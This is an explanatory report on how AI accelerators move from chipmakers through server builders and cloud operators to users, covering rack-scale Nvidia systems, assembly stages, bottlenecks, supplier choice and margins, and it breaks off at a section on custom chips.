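# AI accelerator sales channels and the spread of frontier compute

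## The companies between a chipmaker and the users of its chips

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks AI computing, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and more than 66% of the computing capacity.

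Most organisations that use these chips never deal with the company that designed them. Foundries, memory makers, contract manufacturers, server brands, distributors and cloud companies stand in between, and many of them publish sales figures. Analysts use those figures to judge who is getting large-scale computing power, or "compute". They often infer that strong demand outside the largest cloud companies means more organisations can train and run the most capable models. To do that, an organisation needs frontier compute, which means control of enough accelerators to develop models that compete with the best of the day. Epoch AI puts the requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips per project, so a bank that buys two hundred chips adds to a server maker's sales but has far too few for frontier development.

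### One accelerator, from design to server

The Nvidia B200, a 2024 model, is a useful example because its costs and prices are fairly well known. Nvidia's engineers produce design files that describe the chip's physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia owns no fabrication plant, so it sends the files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces the circuits on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a single package.

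Almost all AI accelerators pass through very few firms early in the supply chain, and the number of possible owners grows only later. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. One firm does close to 90% of advanced packaging, which gives that layer a score of 8,100 out of 10,000. Cloud platforms score 1,410, about the same as a market with seven equal competitors.

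Nvidia pays for the work up to this point. Its annual report lists the three memory makers as its suppliers, according to Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The suppliers would then share about a fifth of that price or less. Nvidia counts the accelerator as inventory until it finds a buyer. Nvidia (2026) reported $31.6 billion of inventory, including unfinished goods, at the end of July 2026.

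Before a packaged accelerator can be used, it must be mounted on a board and built into a server with ordinary processors, network adapters, power supplies and cooling. Two kinds of company do this. Original design manufacturers (ODMs), mostly from Taiwan, design and build servers for other companies under contract. Foxconn (also called Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron are among the largest. The main original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which sell servers under their own brands, are Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro. Chipmakers have largely left server manufacturing. Schell (2024), in *State of the Art AI Data Centers*, gives the example of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, which announced that it would sell off the factories of the server builder ZT Systems when it agreed to buy the company.

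The same factory can handle the same chip under three ownership arrangements, and the physical work may look identical in each. In the first, Foxconn and Wistron assemble goods for Nvidia as contractors and earn a fee. In the second, an ODM buys the accelerator from Nvidia and owns it until it sells the finished server. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual accounts, includes ODMs among its "direct customers", together with OEMs, distributors, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators. In the third, a cloud company buys the chips from Nvidia and pays an outside firm to complete the build, so the cloud company owns the chips while they are in that firm's factory.

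Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which, as Epoch AI points out, may be a server assembler with no plan to run the chips. Customers usually pay later. In July 2026, Nvidia's customers owed it $63.1 billion, roughly sixty days of sales at that quarter's revenue of $96.2 billion. An accelerator can therefore count as sold before Nvidia has been paid and before the eventual operator has received it.

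### From the server to the person who rents it

Servers are installed in racks, which go to whoever operates the data centre. In the newest systems, each rack is sold and run as one computer. The biggest operators are the hyperscalers, a term that usually covers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and here also includes Oracle. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity by Epoch AI's figures, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Some AI developers, ordinary firms and national laboratories also buy machines for their own use. Sovereign AI projects, which governments support in the national interest, appear to belong mostly to companies, many of them neoclouds.

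Once the operator has taken delivery and paid, the server maker has no further role in the chain. The operator owns the accelerators, sometimes jointly with a property developer or with investors in a company set up for the purpose. Customers who rent capacity pay for time on the accelerators and acquire no hardware. Some customers rent the capacity out again, as Microsoft does with compute it rents from neoclouds.

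Distributors and system integrators are two more kinds of intermediary. Distributors, such as Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, buy hardware in volume and resell it, mainly to dealers and to customers too small to interest the manufacturer. System integrators combine parts from several suppliers into a system that works on arrival. Penguin Solutions does this for AI clusters, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, sells whole data centres in a similar way. The term can be confusing because it is also used for companies that fit software into a client's business. Nvidia uses it in this second sense when it calls Infosys, Wipro and Tech Mahindra "global systems integrators", and such companies may not handle hardware at all.

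### Three routes to a data centre

Most accelerators reach their operator in one of three ways, and each leaves a different trail in the published accounts.

A cloud company can have its own chip made. Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom, a chip company, turns it into a physical design and places orders with TSMC. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom, so the sale appears in Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI had to price Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips directly. That is beginning to change, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of TPUs for itself in 2026.

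The second route runs from a merchant chipmaker such as Nvidia through an ODM to the operator, with no server brand in between. The market research firm IDC calls this category ODM Direct. This route suits hyperscalers, which have the engineers to specify their own machines and order enough of them to use a factory's full capacity.

On the third route, an OEM buys the accelerators, builds or commissions the server, and sells it under its own name with support and often financing. Neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies mostly buy this way. The second and third routes together bring Nvidia far more revenue than direct sales of finished machines. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest.

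The second and third routes differ in who sells the machine. A brand may well hire a contract maker to build it, so a factory's output alone does not show which route a server took. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an outline of how AI investment enters the national accounts, describes server assembly as much harder to trace than the chip stages before it, because servers have so many components and the work is spread over Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

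### Two meanings of "Tier 2"

Market commentators often sort these companies into tiers, and they apply the same label to server makers and cloud companies. ABI Research's *The Dynamics of AI Data Centers and the Evolving Role of OEMs* gives Supermicro and HPE as examples of "Tier One OEMs". Schell, an analyst at the same firm, also puts Dell and Lenovo in the first tier and calls the remaining brands "challengers". Neither piece sets a threshold in revenue or units. Supermicro belongs at the top of a ranking by AI servers, but well below Dell in a ranking by total company revenue.

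TechInsights' *AI-Driven Growth*, a server market forecast, uses "tier-2" to describe cloud providers rather than server makers. It attributes the growth of Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and HPE largely to tier-2 clouds and corporate buyers, while hyperscalers were turning to ODMs. Tier 1 server makers such as Dell therefore sell to Tier 2 clouds. Anyone who takes "Tier 2 demand" to mean sales by small server brands will look at the wrong companies' accounts and miss Dell's sales.

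Below, "Tier 2 OEM" means a server brand smaller than the market leaders, which are taken to be Schell's four companies. Cloud companies have no tier number and are called hyperscalers, neoclouds or smaller clouds.

### Sold, owned and used

If Dell builds a rack with 72 Nvidia accelerators and sells it to CoreWeave, which rents it to OpenAI, the rack belongs in four counts: Nvidia's chip sales, Dell's server sales, the compute CoreWeave owns and the compute OpenAI uses.

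| Count | Company concerned | What the rack adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Nvidia | 72 accelerators, on delivery to Dell |
| Servers sold | Dell | One rack, at a price that includes the accelerators |
| Chips owned | CoreWeave | 72 accelerators, until CoreWeave disposes of them |
| Chips used | OpenAI | 72 accelerators, for the length of the rental |

Adding Nvidia's revenue to Dell's double-counts chips, because Dell's server revenue includes the cost of the Nvidia chips inside the servers. Epoch AI quotes an estimate of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 B200-generation accelerators, or $44,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. The chip accounts for $30,000 to $40,000 of that, and the remainder pays for processors, networking and other parts of the rack. A server maker's sales can also rise because each machine contains more expensive parts, even if the number of accelerators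 stays the same.

The counts also include the same chips at different times. Nvidia records its sale first. Dell books its own sale only after it builds and delivers the rack, and Epoch AI assumes that weeks or months more pass before the chips are installed and running. Because the market is growing so fast, a quarter's chip sales are a poor guide to how many chips are switched on in that quarter.

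The difference between owning and using compute matters most when judging how widely frontier compute is spreading. Epoch AI's ownership estimates credit rented compute to the cloud company. *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes Epoch AI's separate series on use. The two can differ greatly. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own little of the compute they depend on. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. So when a neocloud doubles its fleet, the number of owners outside the hyperscalers may grow while the extra capacity goes to a developer that was already at the frontier. A newcomer might also rent enough compute to train a leading model without ever appearing in an ownership table.

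Even a correct figure for the compute a company owns can differ from the amount it uses for its best model. Google divides its accelerators among its research laboratory Google DeepMind, its search and advertising products, and outside cloud customers. Meta has no cloud business, but it also uses accelerators to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and it rents additional ones from Google and CoreWeave.

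### A common unit, and what it misses

Accelerators differ so much in power that counting them is of limited use. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a stock of mixed chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip, Epoch AI calculates

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

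and adds up the results. The rates are for dense arithmetic, which means they leave out the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the 16-bit rate takes its place. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100e.

In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100 equivalents. Unit shipments rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but capacity doubled because the mix shifted towards stronger chips.

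H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the two count as about the same, although buyers pay more for the H200 and can fit larger models on it. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, can limit an accelerator even when its peak arithmetic speed is high. The links between chips also matter because a large model runs on many accelerators that constantly exchange results.

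These omissions matter most for inference, the running of models after training. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Measuring capacity in H100e would have left out much of that gain.

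The larger problem for training is that an H100e total for "everyone else" doesn't show whether the chips are together or scattered. Fifty thousand H100e in one well-connected data centre can train a single model, but if the same total is spread over a hundred companies, none of them has frontier compute.

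## Building and installing a rack-scale system

The machine that holds accelerators largely determines how fast they can exchange results. For years Nvidia's standard product for large models was a server with eight GPUs. Most of its recent GPUs instead go into rack-scale systems, in which a full cabinet runs as one computer. This change has raised the smallest sensible purchase from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, and many existing data centres can't house the new systems.

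### From eight chips to seventy-two

The GPUs inside a server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range link. Data for a GPU in another server goes through a network card and over an Ethernet or InfiniBand network, which is much slower. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for its newest generation, Vera Rubin, lists 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth per GPU. The eight-GPU server of that generation, the HGX Rubin NVL8, has 1.6 TB/s of outside networking, or 0.2 TB/s per GPU, so each GPU has 18 times as much bandwidth over NVLink as it does to other servers. In the rack-scale version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, all 72 GPUs communicate at the full NVLink speed.

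This matters most for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. In a very large model the experts occupy many chips, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, layer after layer. If an operator spreads the experts evenly over 72 GPUs in nine eight-GPU servers, about eight in nine transfers cross the slow network, because each server holds only a ninth of the experts, whereas none cross it in an NVL72 rack. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server vendor's guide, adds that each hop through the outside network causes delay, which users notice when a model is answering them.

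The rack's other advantage is its larger memory. A server with eight Rubin GPUs has 2.3 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and a rack with 72 has 20.7 terabytes. At 8 bits per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte and fits in the server with room for working data. A ten-trillion-parameter model takes up ten terabytes, so it is too large for the server but fits comfortably in the rack.

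Rack-scale systems are much less useful for smaller models, because an operator can run a separate copy on each server and the copies hardly need to communicate. Developers trained the frontier models of 2023 on large clusters of eight-GPU machines by keeping the heaviest traffic within each machine. An organisation without rack-scale systems can still train frontier models, but at a disadvantage.

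The size of that disadvantage is hard to work out from Nvidia's figures. In the datasheet, Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks can train a ten-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that the previous generation would need. Both generations in that comparison use 72-GPU racks, so the saving comes from newer chips and faster links. Nvidia also projects a fourfold saving for the new eight-GPU server over its predecessor, though with a different model.

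### Inside an NVL72 rack

Nvidia shipped its first NVL72 racks, the GB200, in 2024 and an improved version, the GB300, in 2025. Both belong to the Grace Blackwell generation, named after its Grace processors and Blackwell GPUs. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped.

The basic layout is the same in both generations. Each of the eighteen compute trays holds four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays carry NVLink traffic between the GPUs. A spine of roughly 5,000 copper cables at the back connects the trays. In the Vera Rubin rack, the spine consists of four cartridges, assembled and tested in advance, which together contain more than two miles of cable. According to Nvidia's technical description, the complete rack has 1.3 million components and weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes).

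*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, examines the system module by module and is the most detailed public account of how the design changed. To double the speed of the links, Nvidia kept the same number of cables, sent signals both ways along each pair of wires at once, and doubled the number of switch chips. Doubling the number of cables instead would have made the spine harder to build and more likely to fail. The table combines Nvidia's specifications with figures from Chu and colleagues.

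| | Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and processors | 72 and 36 | 72 and 36 |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| Power draw | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |
| Cooling of compute trays | 85% liquid, 15% air | 100% liquid |
| Assembly time per compute tray | about 2 hours | about 5 minutes |

Power enters the rack as alternating current at 415 to 480 volts. Power shelves convert it to direct current at 50 volts and feed it to a busbar, a metal rail at the back that supplies the trays. At 50 volts, 220 kilowatts requires 4,400 amperes, which is enough current that the busbar needs its own liquid cooling.

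The boards reduce the voltage further, and in the new design they do so as close to the chips as possible. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. A Rubin board draws about 4,800 watts, which takes 400 amperes at 12 volts but only 96 at 50 volts. Delivering it at the higher voltage cuts the loss by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{400}{96}\right)^2 \approx 17$$

AI workloads also make power demand rise and fall abruptly, because thousands of GPUs start and finish each step together. Capacitors in the rack absorb part of each swing, and Nvidia says they lower peak current by up to 25%.

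Almost all of this power turns into heat. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips and returns to a coolant distribution unit, a set of pumps and heat exchangers that passes the heat to the building's own water loop. One unit can serve about ten GB200 racks. Vera Rubin racks produce far more heat, so Chu and colleagues expect operators to move to larger units that can still serve about ten racks each. Nvidia designed the racks for coolant that enters at 45°C, warm enough for outside air to cool it in many climates without compressors. Blackwell systems could already run on coolant above 40°C, but most operators still designed for 20 to 30°C.

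When the GB200 came out, many data centres could not power or cool a cabinet that drew more than 100 kilowatts. Nvidia therefore offered a second version that spread the 72 GPUs over two cabinets. Vera Rubin has no such version. A buyer whose building can't support the full rack has to choose eight-GPU servers, move into someone else's data centre, or rent computing capacity.

AMD's competing rack, Helios, also holds up to 72 accelerators. Wang (2025) reported in *2025 OCP Summit* that AMD developed it with Meta around a wider cabinet, Open Rack Wide, and gave it more than 30 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Wang considers it the more open design because hyperscalers can alter it without tying themselves to one vendor. In the wider cabinet, however, signals travel further across the circuit boards and may weaken. AMD leaves its rack assemblers to buy part of the ordinary memory, whereas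 Nvidia buys the memory for its racks itself at volume prices. Chu and colleagues conclude that Helios buyers are more exposed when memory prices rise, but they still estimate that a Vera Rubin rack has a 14% to 15% higher capital cost per GPU. Helios was moving into mass production in mid-2026, together with Vera Rubin and the newest Google and Amazon chips, according to *New GPU and ASIC platforms to drive stronger server shipments in 2H26* (Lee, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

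### From board to cluster

Manufacturers number the stages of assembly, from single parts up to complete clusters. The levels that matter for a rack are 6 (the board), 10 (the tray), 11 (the rack) and 12 (the cluster). Definitions vary slightly between companies, particularly for the highest levels.

At level 6, machines solder the GPUs, processors and power components onto a circuit board. Technicians test the connections electrically, then power up the board to check that every chip responds. Dixon's *AI Servers Are Reshaping the Entire Electronics Supply Chain* explains that these boards are difficult to make because the chip packages are large and the copper heats unevenly, so parts can warp during soldering. Defects are also hard to find and repair on such a crowded board. Wistron and Foxconn make most of the boards for both Blackwell and Rubin. For Rubin, they also attach the cold plates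 at this stage, which was previously done at level 10.

At level 10, the assembler turns the boards into a working tray by adding network cards, storage, power conversion and management electronics. It then installs the firmware and runs the tray under load, watching for memory errors and overheating. Cables were the main source of trouble in Grace Blackwell trays. They were delicate and workers had to thread them through a very dense chassis, where a scratch or a damaged end could cause a fault. The Vera Rubin tray has no internal cables. Its modules plug into a midplane, a circuit board across the middle of the tray, which is why Nvidia can quote an assembly time of five minutes, or one minute in a later post.

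At Level 11, the assembler installs the trays, spine, power shelves and coolant pipes in the rack, checks the pipes for leaks under pressure, and runs all 72 GPUs together to expose weak links. Supermicro's *Architecting Scalable Inference* uses "L11" for full racks with servers, switches, cables and cooling. Assembling a whole Vera Rubin rack takes around two hours, down from about two days, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. Testing needs much more power and cooling than assembly does. A plant that tests fifty racks at once at 200 kilowatts each needs ten megawatts and a liquid-cooling system to match, which smaller server makers may not have.

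The typical faults at this level are coolant leaks at the connectors, which can damage electronics, and bad links in the spine, which can cut a GPU off from the other 71. Nvidia made the newer rack more tolerant of faults in the switch trays, so technicians can replace a tray while the rack keeps running.

Level 12 joins many racks into a cluster, and much of the work has to happen at the data centre. Crews connect the racks with optical cables, install the software, and run communication tests and trial jobs across the whole system. Optical links sometimes drop out and recover, and Chu and colleagues are certain this will happen continually in a large cluster. One unreliable link can stall a training run that depends on every GPU finishing its step.

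The operator or a contractor usually leads this last stage, and the larger operators add their own equipment. CoreWeave, for example, fits its Vera Rubin racks with its own coolant valves and rack manager, which controls power and temperature.

Failures at this stage often originate outside the rack. *Counting Real AI Capacity* (Bajarin, 2026) describes sites that have their GPUs, racks, transformers and substation but earn nothing, because the cooling loop has not passed its first fill or the only crew able to certify the racks is busy elsewhere. Bajarin counts fourteen gates between a GPU order and compute that an operator can charge for.

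### What Nvidia fixes and what it leaves to others

With Grace Blackwell, many companies bought finished boards from Nvidia and built their own compute trays around them. Hyperscalers specified much of the front half of the tray, including the network cards, local storage, power delivery and management electronics.

Vera Rubin allows less of this. Customers can replace only the power module, the management module and the BlueField-4, a processor that handles the tray's outside network traffic. Each replacement must have the shape and dimensions Nvidia sets, and hyperscalers have been redesigning their own network processors to fit. Chu and colleagues expect the standard BlueField-4 to go mainly to CoreWeave and smaller neoclouds, which are less able to design a substitute.

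Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can assemble the new trays automatically. A smaller ODM or OEM can have one of them make its trays or assemble them by hand, which is slower but much easier than it was with Blackwell. So although Nvidia sets nearly the whole design, not every server maker has to take finished trays.

Nvidia's influence is also spreading beyond the rack. In its technical account of the platform, Nvidia describes the data centre rather than the server as the unit of compute, and it publishes a reference design for the entire facility.

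The server brands still integrate and test racks, deliver, install and repair them, and often extend credit to buyers. *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes OEMs as competing through rack-scale and liquid-cooling products, with Dell relying on its scale among corporate customers and Supermicro on cooling. Supermicro (2026) advertises cabinets that arrive with systems and cooling parts already fitted, on frames certified for more than 5,500 pounds.

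Early deliveries came through both OEMs and ODMs. Dell delivered the first Vera Rubin rack that CoreWeave brought up, on 1 June 2026, according to the blog post *Substrate bill comes due*. The Taiwanese news outlet SETN reported in August that Foxconn had shipped its first racks to Microsoft (*Vera Rubin第四季出貨 進補台廠9檔*).

Smaller brands can sell the same machine. ASUS showed its own 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack in November and said it would increase shipments in the fourth quarter, but EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) notes that the company gave no target, order count or customer names. A longer list of brands is weak evidence of wider supply, because every brand depends on Nvidia for the GPUs. Brands may also share a production line, as ASUS and a larger rival would if both got their trays from Quanta.

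### How far rack assembly is a bottleneck

Several analysts argued in 2026 that the ability to build and install complete systems had become a tighter limit than the supply of chips. Dixon, who runs a marketing agency for the electronics assembly industry, makes the case most directly. In an opinion piece, Dixon expects the next stage of growth to depend less on access to accelerators than on the industry's ability to build reliable systems around them. But final system integration is only one of seven possible limits Dixon names, along with memory, chip packaging, substrates, circuit boards, power and liquid cooling, and Dixon doesn't estimate how much integration capacity exists. The piece's own figures show contract makers growing very fast, with Wistron's revenue up 144% year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and Quanta's up 67%.

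Chu and colleagues provide better evidence because they examined the assembly work itself. They found that assembly had become harder, that cables were the main point of failure in Grace Blackwell trays, and that Nvidia redesigned the tray largely for that reason. They also found that automated tray assembly was concentrated in three firms. A fire or labour dispute at one of them could delay a large share of the world's new racks. However, they do not report a capacity shortage at the three firms, and their analysis dates from February, months before volume production.

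Assembling compute trays was probably never the slowest step. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 25,000 trays. At two hours per tray, a hundred workstations running day and night would finish them in about three weeks. At five minutes per tray, they would finish in less than a day. Testing and repair take longer, and a shortage of power or cooling at the factory could delay finished racks at that stage.

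Reports from the supply chain during the year were mixed:

- In June, suppliers told DIGITIMES that the change of generation was nearly over and that they were racing to keep up with orders, according to Lee (2026), in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*. Quanta reported no complications in mass production that month, although Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rubin AI Servers to Ship to Customers by August*, expected modest volumes at first.
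- By late August there was a gap before volume production, which server makers filled with Grace Blackwell racks, servers for Google's and Amazon's chips, and ordinary servers, as Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, described.
- In November, Lee and Li (2026), in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, reported that Vera Rubin faced supply constraints.

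Memory is at least as plausible a cause of a supply constraint as assembly, since Chu and colleagues had already found memory makers struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia asked for. The clearest case of a rack-level part causing concern is the midplane circuit board in the next design, Kyber, which will hold 144 GPUs. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Levi Li, 2026) covered reports that the board was difficult to manufacture and could delay the rack to 2028. Nvidia denied any change to its schedule.

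The case for a bottleneck at the data centre is stronger. Bajarin considers power, cooling, construction and commissioning the hardest constraints, rather than the chip, and SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* identifies labour as a structural limit that money alone can't remove. One response is modular construction, where sections of the data centre are built in factories and joined on site.

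Access to frontier compute depends more on power connections and heavy electrical equipment, which take years to obtain, than on assembly lines. New factories would relieve a shortage of assembly lines fairly quickly, and small buyers would benefit too. Bajarin finds that much of the advantage for 2027 and 2028 went to operators that placed their orders in 2024 and 2025, and therefore expects usable capacity to be smaller and more concentrated than public announcements imply.

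### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators and a purchase of ten racks

A developer that wants 100,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks, which hold 72 each, needs 1,389 racks. The table compares that cluster with a purchase of ten racks. Dixon values a GB300 rack at $3 million to $4.5 million. Chu and colleagues estimate that capital cost per GPU has risen 45% since the GB300. The table adds that percentage to the GB300 prices to get prices for Vera Rubin, which are therefore only approximate.

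| | 100,000 accelerators | Ten racks |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,389 | 10 |
| Accelerators | 100,008 | 720 |
| Rack power, GB300 | 167–194 MW | 1.2–1.4 MW |
| Rack power, Vera Rubin | 250–306 MW | 1.8–2.2 MW |
| Rack spending, GB300 | $4.2–6.3 billion | $30–45 million |
| Rack spending, Vera Rubin | $6.0–9.1 billion | $44–65 million |
| Coolant units, at ten racks each | 139 | 1 |
| Weight, Vera Rubin | about 2,500 tonnes | about 18 tonnes |

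These totals cover only the accelerator racks. Buildings, cooling plant, storage and the network between racks add to the cost and power use. In Nvidia's standard layout for 1,152 Rubin GPUs, only 16 of the 40 racks are NVL72s, and the others hold processors, storage, network switches and specialised inference chips. Operators can save power by running each GPU at 1,800 watts instead of the maximum 2,300, which reduces speed by a smaller percentage than power. Nvidia says that planning for the lower setting can let the same power supply support up to 30% more GPUs.

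The computing power of 100,000 accelerators depends on the chip generation. A Rubin GPU performs 17.5 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations per second, while an H100 performs about two quadrillion. The 100,000-GPU Vera Rubin cluster is therefore equivalent to roughly 880,000 H100s, and the ten racks to about 6,400.

The network also becomes harder to build with size. If every switch has $k$ ports and the network has $L$ layers of switches, the largest number of GPUs it can connect at full speed is

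$$N = 2\left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^L$$

One of Nvidia's InfiniBand switches has 72 ports that run at the full speed of a Vera Rubin GPU's outside connection. Two layers of these switches can connect up to 2,592 GPUs, more than enough for ten racks. Three layers can connect 93,312, just short of the large cluster. To connect more, the cluster's builder can split each GPU's connection into two half-speed links and run them through two parallel networks. Each switch then has 144 ports, which raises the three-layer limit to 746,496 GPUs. This design needs more cabling and has more links that can fail.

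Ten racks need about two megawatts, which a buyer can often lease in an existing data centre if the building has liquid cooling. A 300-megawatt cluster usually needs its own site and a major grid connection. Yet a server maker reports about the same revenue from selling ten racks to each of 139 customers as from selling the whole cluster to a single developer.

A ten-rack buyer would need almost twelve years to repeat a training run that takes the large cluster one month, even at equal efficiency. The same buyer could, however, serve a ten-trillion-parameter model to its own customers if it could get the weights, because a single Vera Rubin rack has enough memory for a model of that size.

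## How buyers choose a supplier and secure chips

A buyer of ten racks and a buyer of 1,389 can order the same Nvidia hardware, but the larger buyer usually goes to an ODM and the smaller one to an OEM. In a shortage, a buyer has to convince its supplier that it can pay and that it will have a building with enough power when the machines arrive.

### From volume to delivery date

A buyer's choice of supplier depends first on the size of its order, because ODMs organise their factories around a few very large customers. Epoch AI cites a January 2025 report that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. At $3.2 million to $3.5 million a rack, $10 billion buys roughly 3,000 racks, enough to keep a production line busy with one customer's design, whereas an order for ten racks would only interrupt the line.

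The buyer then has to judge how much engineering it can do itself. A company that buys from an ODM writes its own specification, tests the firmware, stocks spare parts and repairs failed trays. Hyperscalers spread the cost of those engineers over hundreds of thousands of servers, which a bank with ten racks can't do. A 7% discount on a $50 million order would save the bank $3.5 million once, but ten hardware specialists could cost that much every year.

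Payment terms narrow the choice further. Contract makers earn so little on each machine that one default is very expensive. At a gross margin of 6%, an ODM that never gets paid for a $100 million order needs almost $1.6 billion of other sales to make up the loss. Server brands can absorb a default more easily, and many have a finance arm or a partner bank.

Lenovo's payment terms depend on the customer, its finance chief, Winston Cheng, explained in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* (2026), an article on server prices from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Large internet companies get ordinary credit. With some neoclouds, Lenovo requires payment in advance or keeps ownership of the GPUs until it is paid. In other cases, an outside lender finances the neocloud, which then pays Lenovo.

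Governments and ordinary firms also want a supplier that will install the system, answer support calls and replace broken parts within hours. Many already have a purchasing agreement with Dell, HPE or Lenovo that covers security and warranty terms. An ODM that serves five or six giant customers has little reason to keep repair staff in every country.

A tight deadline can outweigh everything else, which helps explain why some large AI developers buy from server brands (OEMs). When Elon Musk's company xAI was building its first supercomputer in Memphis in 2024, Musk said Dell was assembling half the racks and Supermicro the other half. The first phase was running in about four months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's two Memphis sites held about 550,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, so OEM sales can include frontier compute.

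The OEM route is not in decline either. Market researchers Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) found that branded server makers had gained share against ODM Direct for two quarters in a row, led by Dell's AI orders.

### What each seller adds and earns

An ODM mainly sells assembly and testing. An OEM also pays for sales staff, management software, warranties and repairs, so it needs a higher margin. The brands' margins in the table come from 第一财经's *AI服务器订单爆了，四巨头业绩狂飙，成本与交付成新考题* (2026), which compares the latest results of four server makers. The chipmaker's margin comes from Nvidia and the contract maker's from Foxconn's annual results for 2024. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administration, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

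| Seller | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Foxconn | about 6% | about 3% |
| Supermicro | 12.7% | – |
| Lenovo, infrastructure division | – | 9.6% |
| Dell, infrastructure division | – | 17% |
| HPE, cloud and AI division | – | 18.4% |

The figures for Dell, HPE and Lenovo make their AI business look more profitable than it is, because the same divisions sell storage and ordinary servers. HPE expects its margin to fall to about 14% in the next financial year as it delivers more large AI systems, which have lower margins, and as component costs rise faster than its prices. Supermicro's gross margin fell from 17.5% to 12.7% in a single quarter, while AI products rose from 59% to 71% of its revenue.

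These margins roughly fit the reported difference in prices. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis found that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell servers. A server that costs $100 to make sells for $106 at Foxconn's gross margin and $115 at Supermicro's, so Foxconn's price is 7% lower. The match is partly luck, because Foxconn's margin includes phones and other electronics, and hyperscalers can use their size to bargain for cheaper chips as well as cheaper assembly.

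### Custom chips

About three-quarters of what Nvidia's largest customers pay it is gross profit, which also gives them a reason to design their own accelerators. A cloud company that commissions its own chip still pays TSMC, the memory makers and a design partner, but it can avoid much of Nvidia's mark-up.

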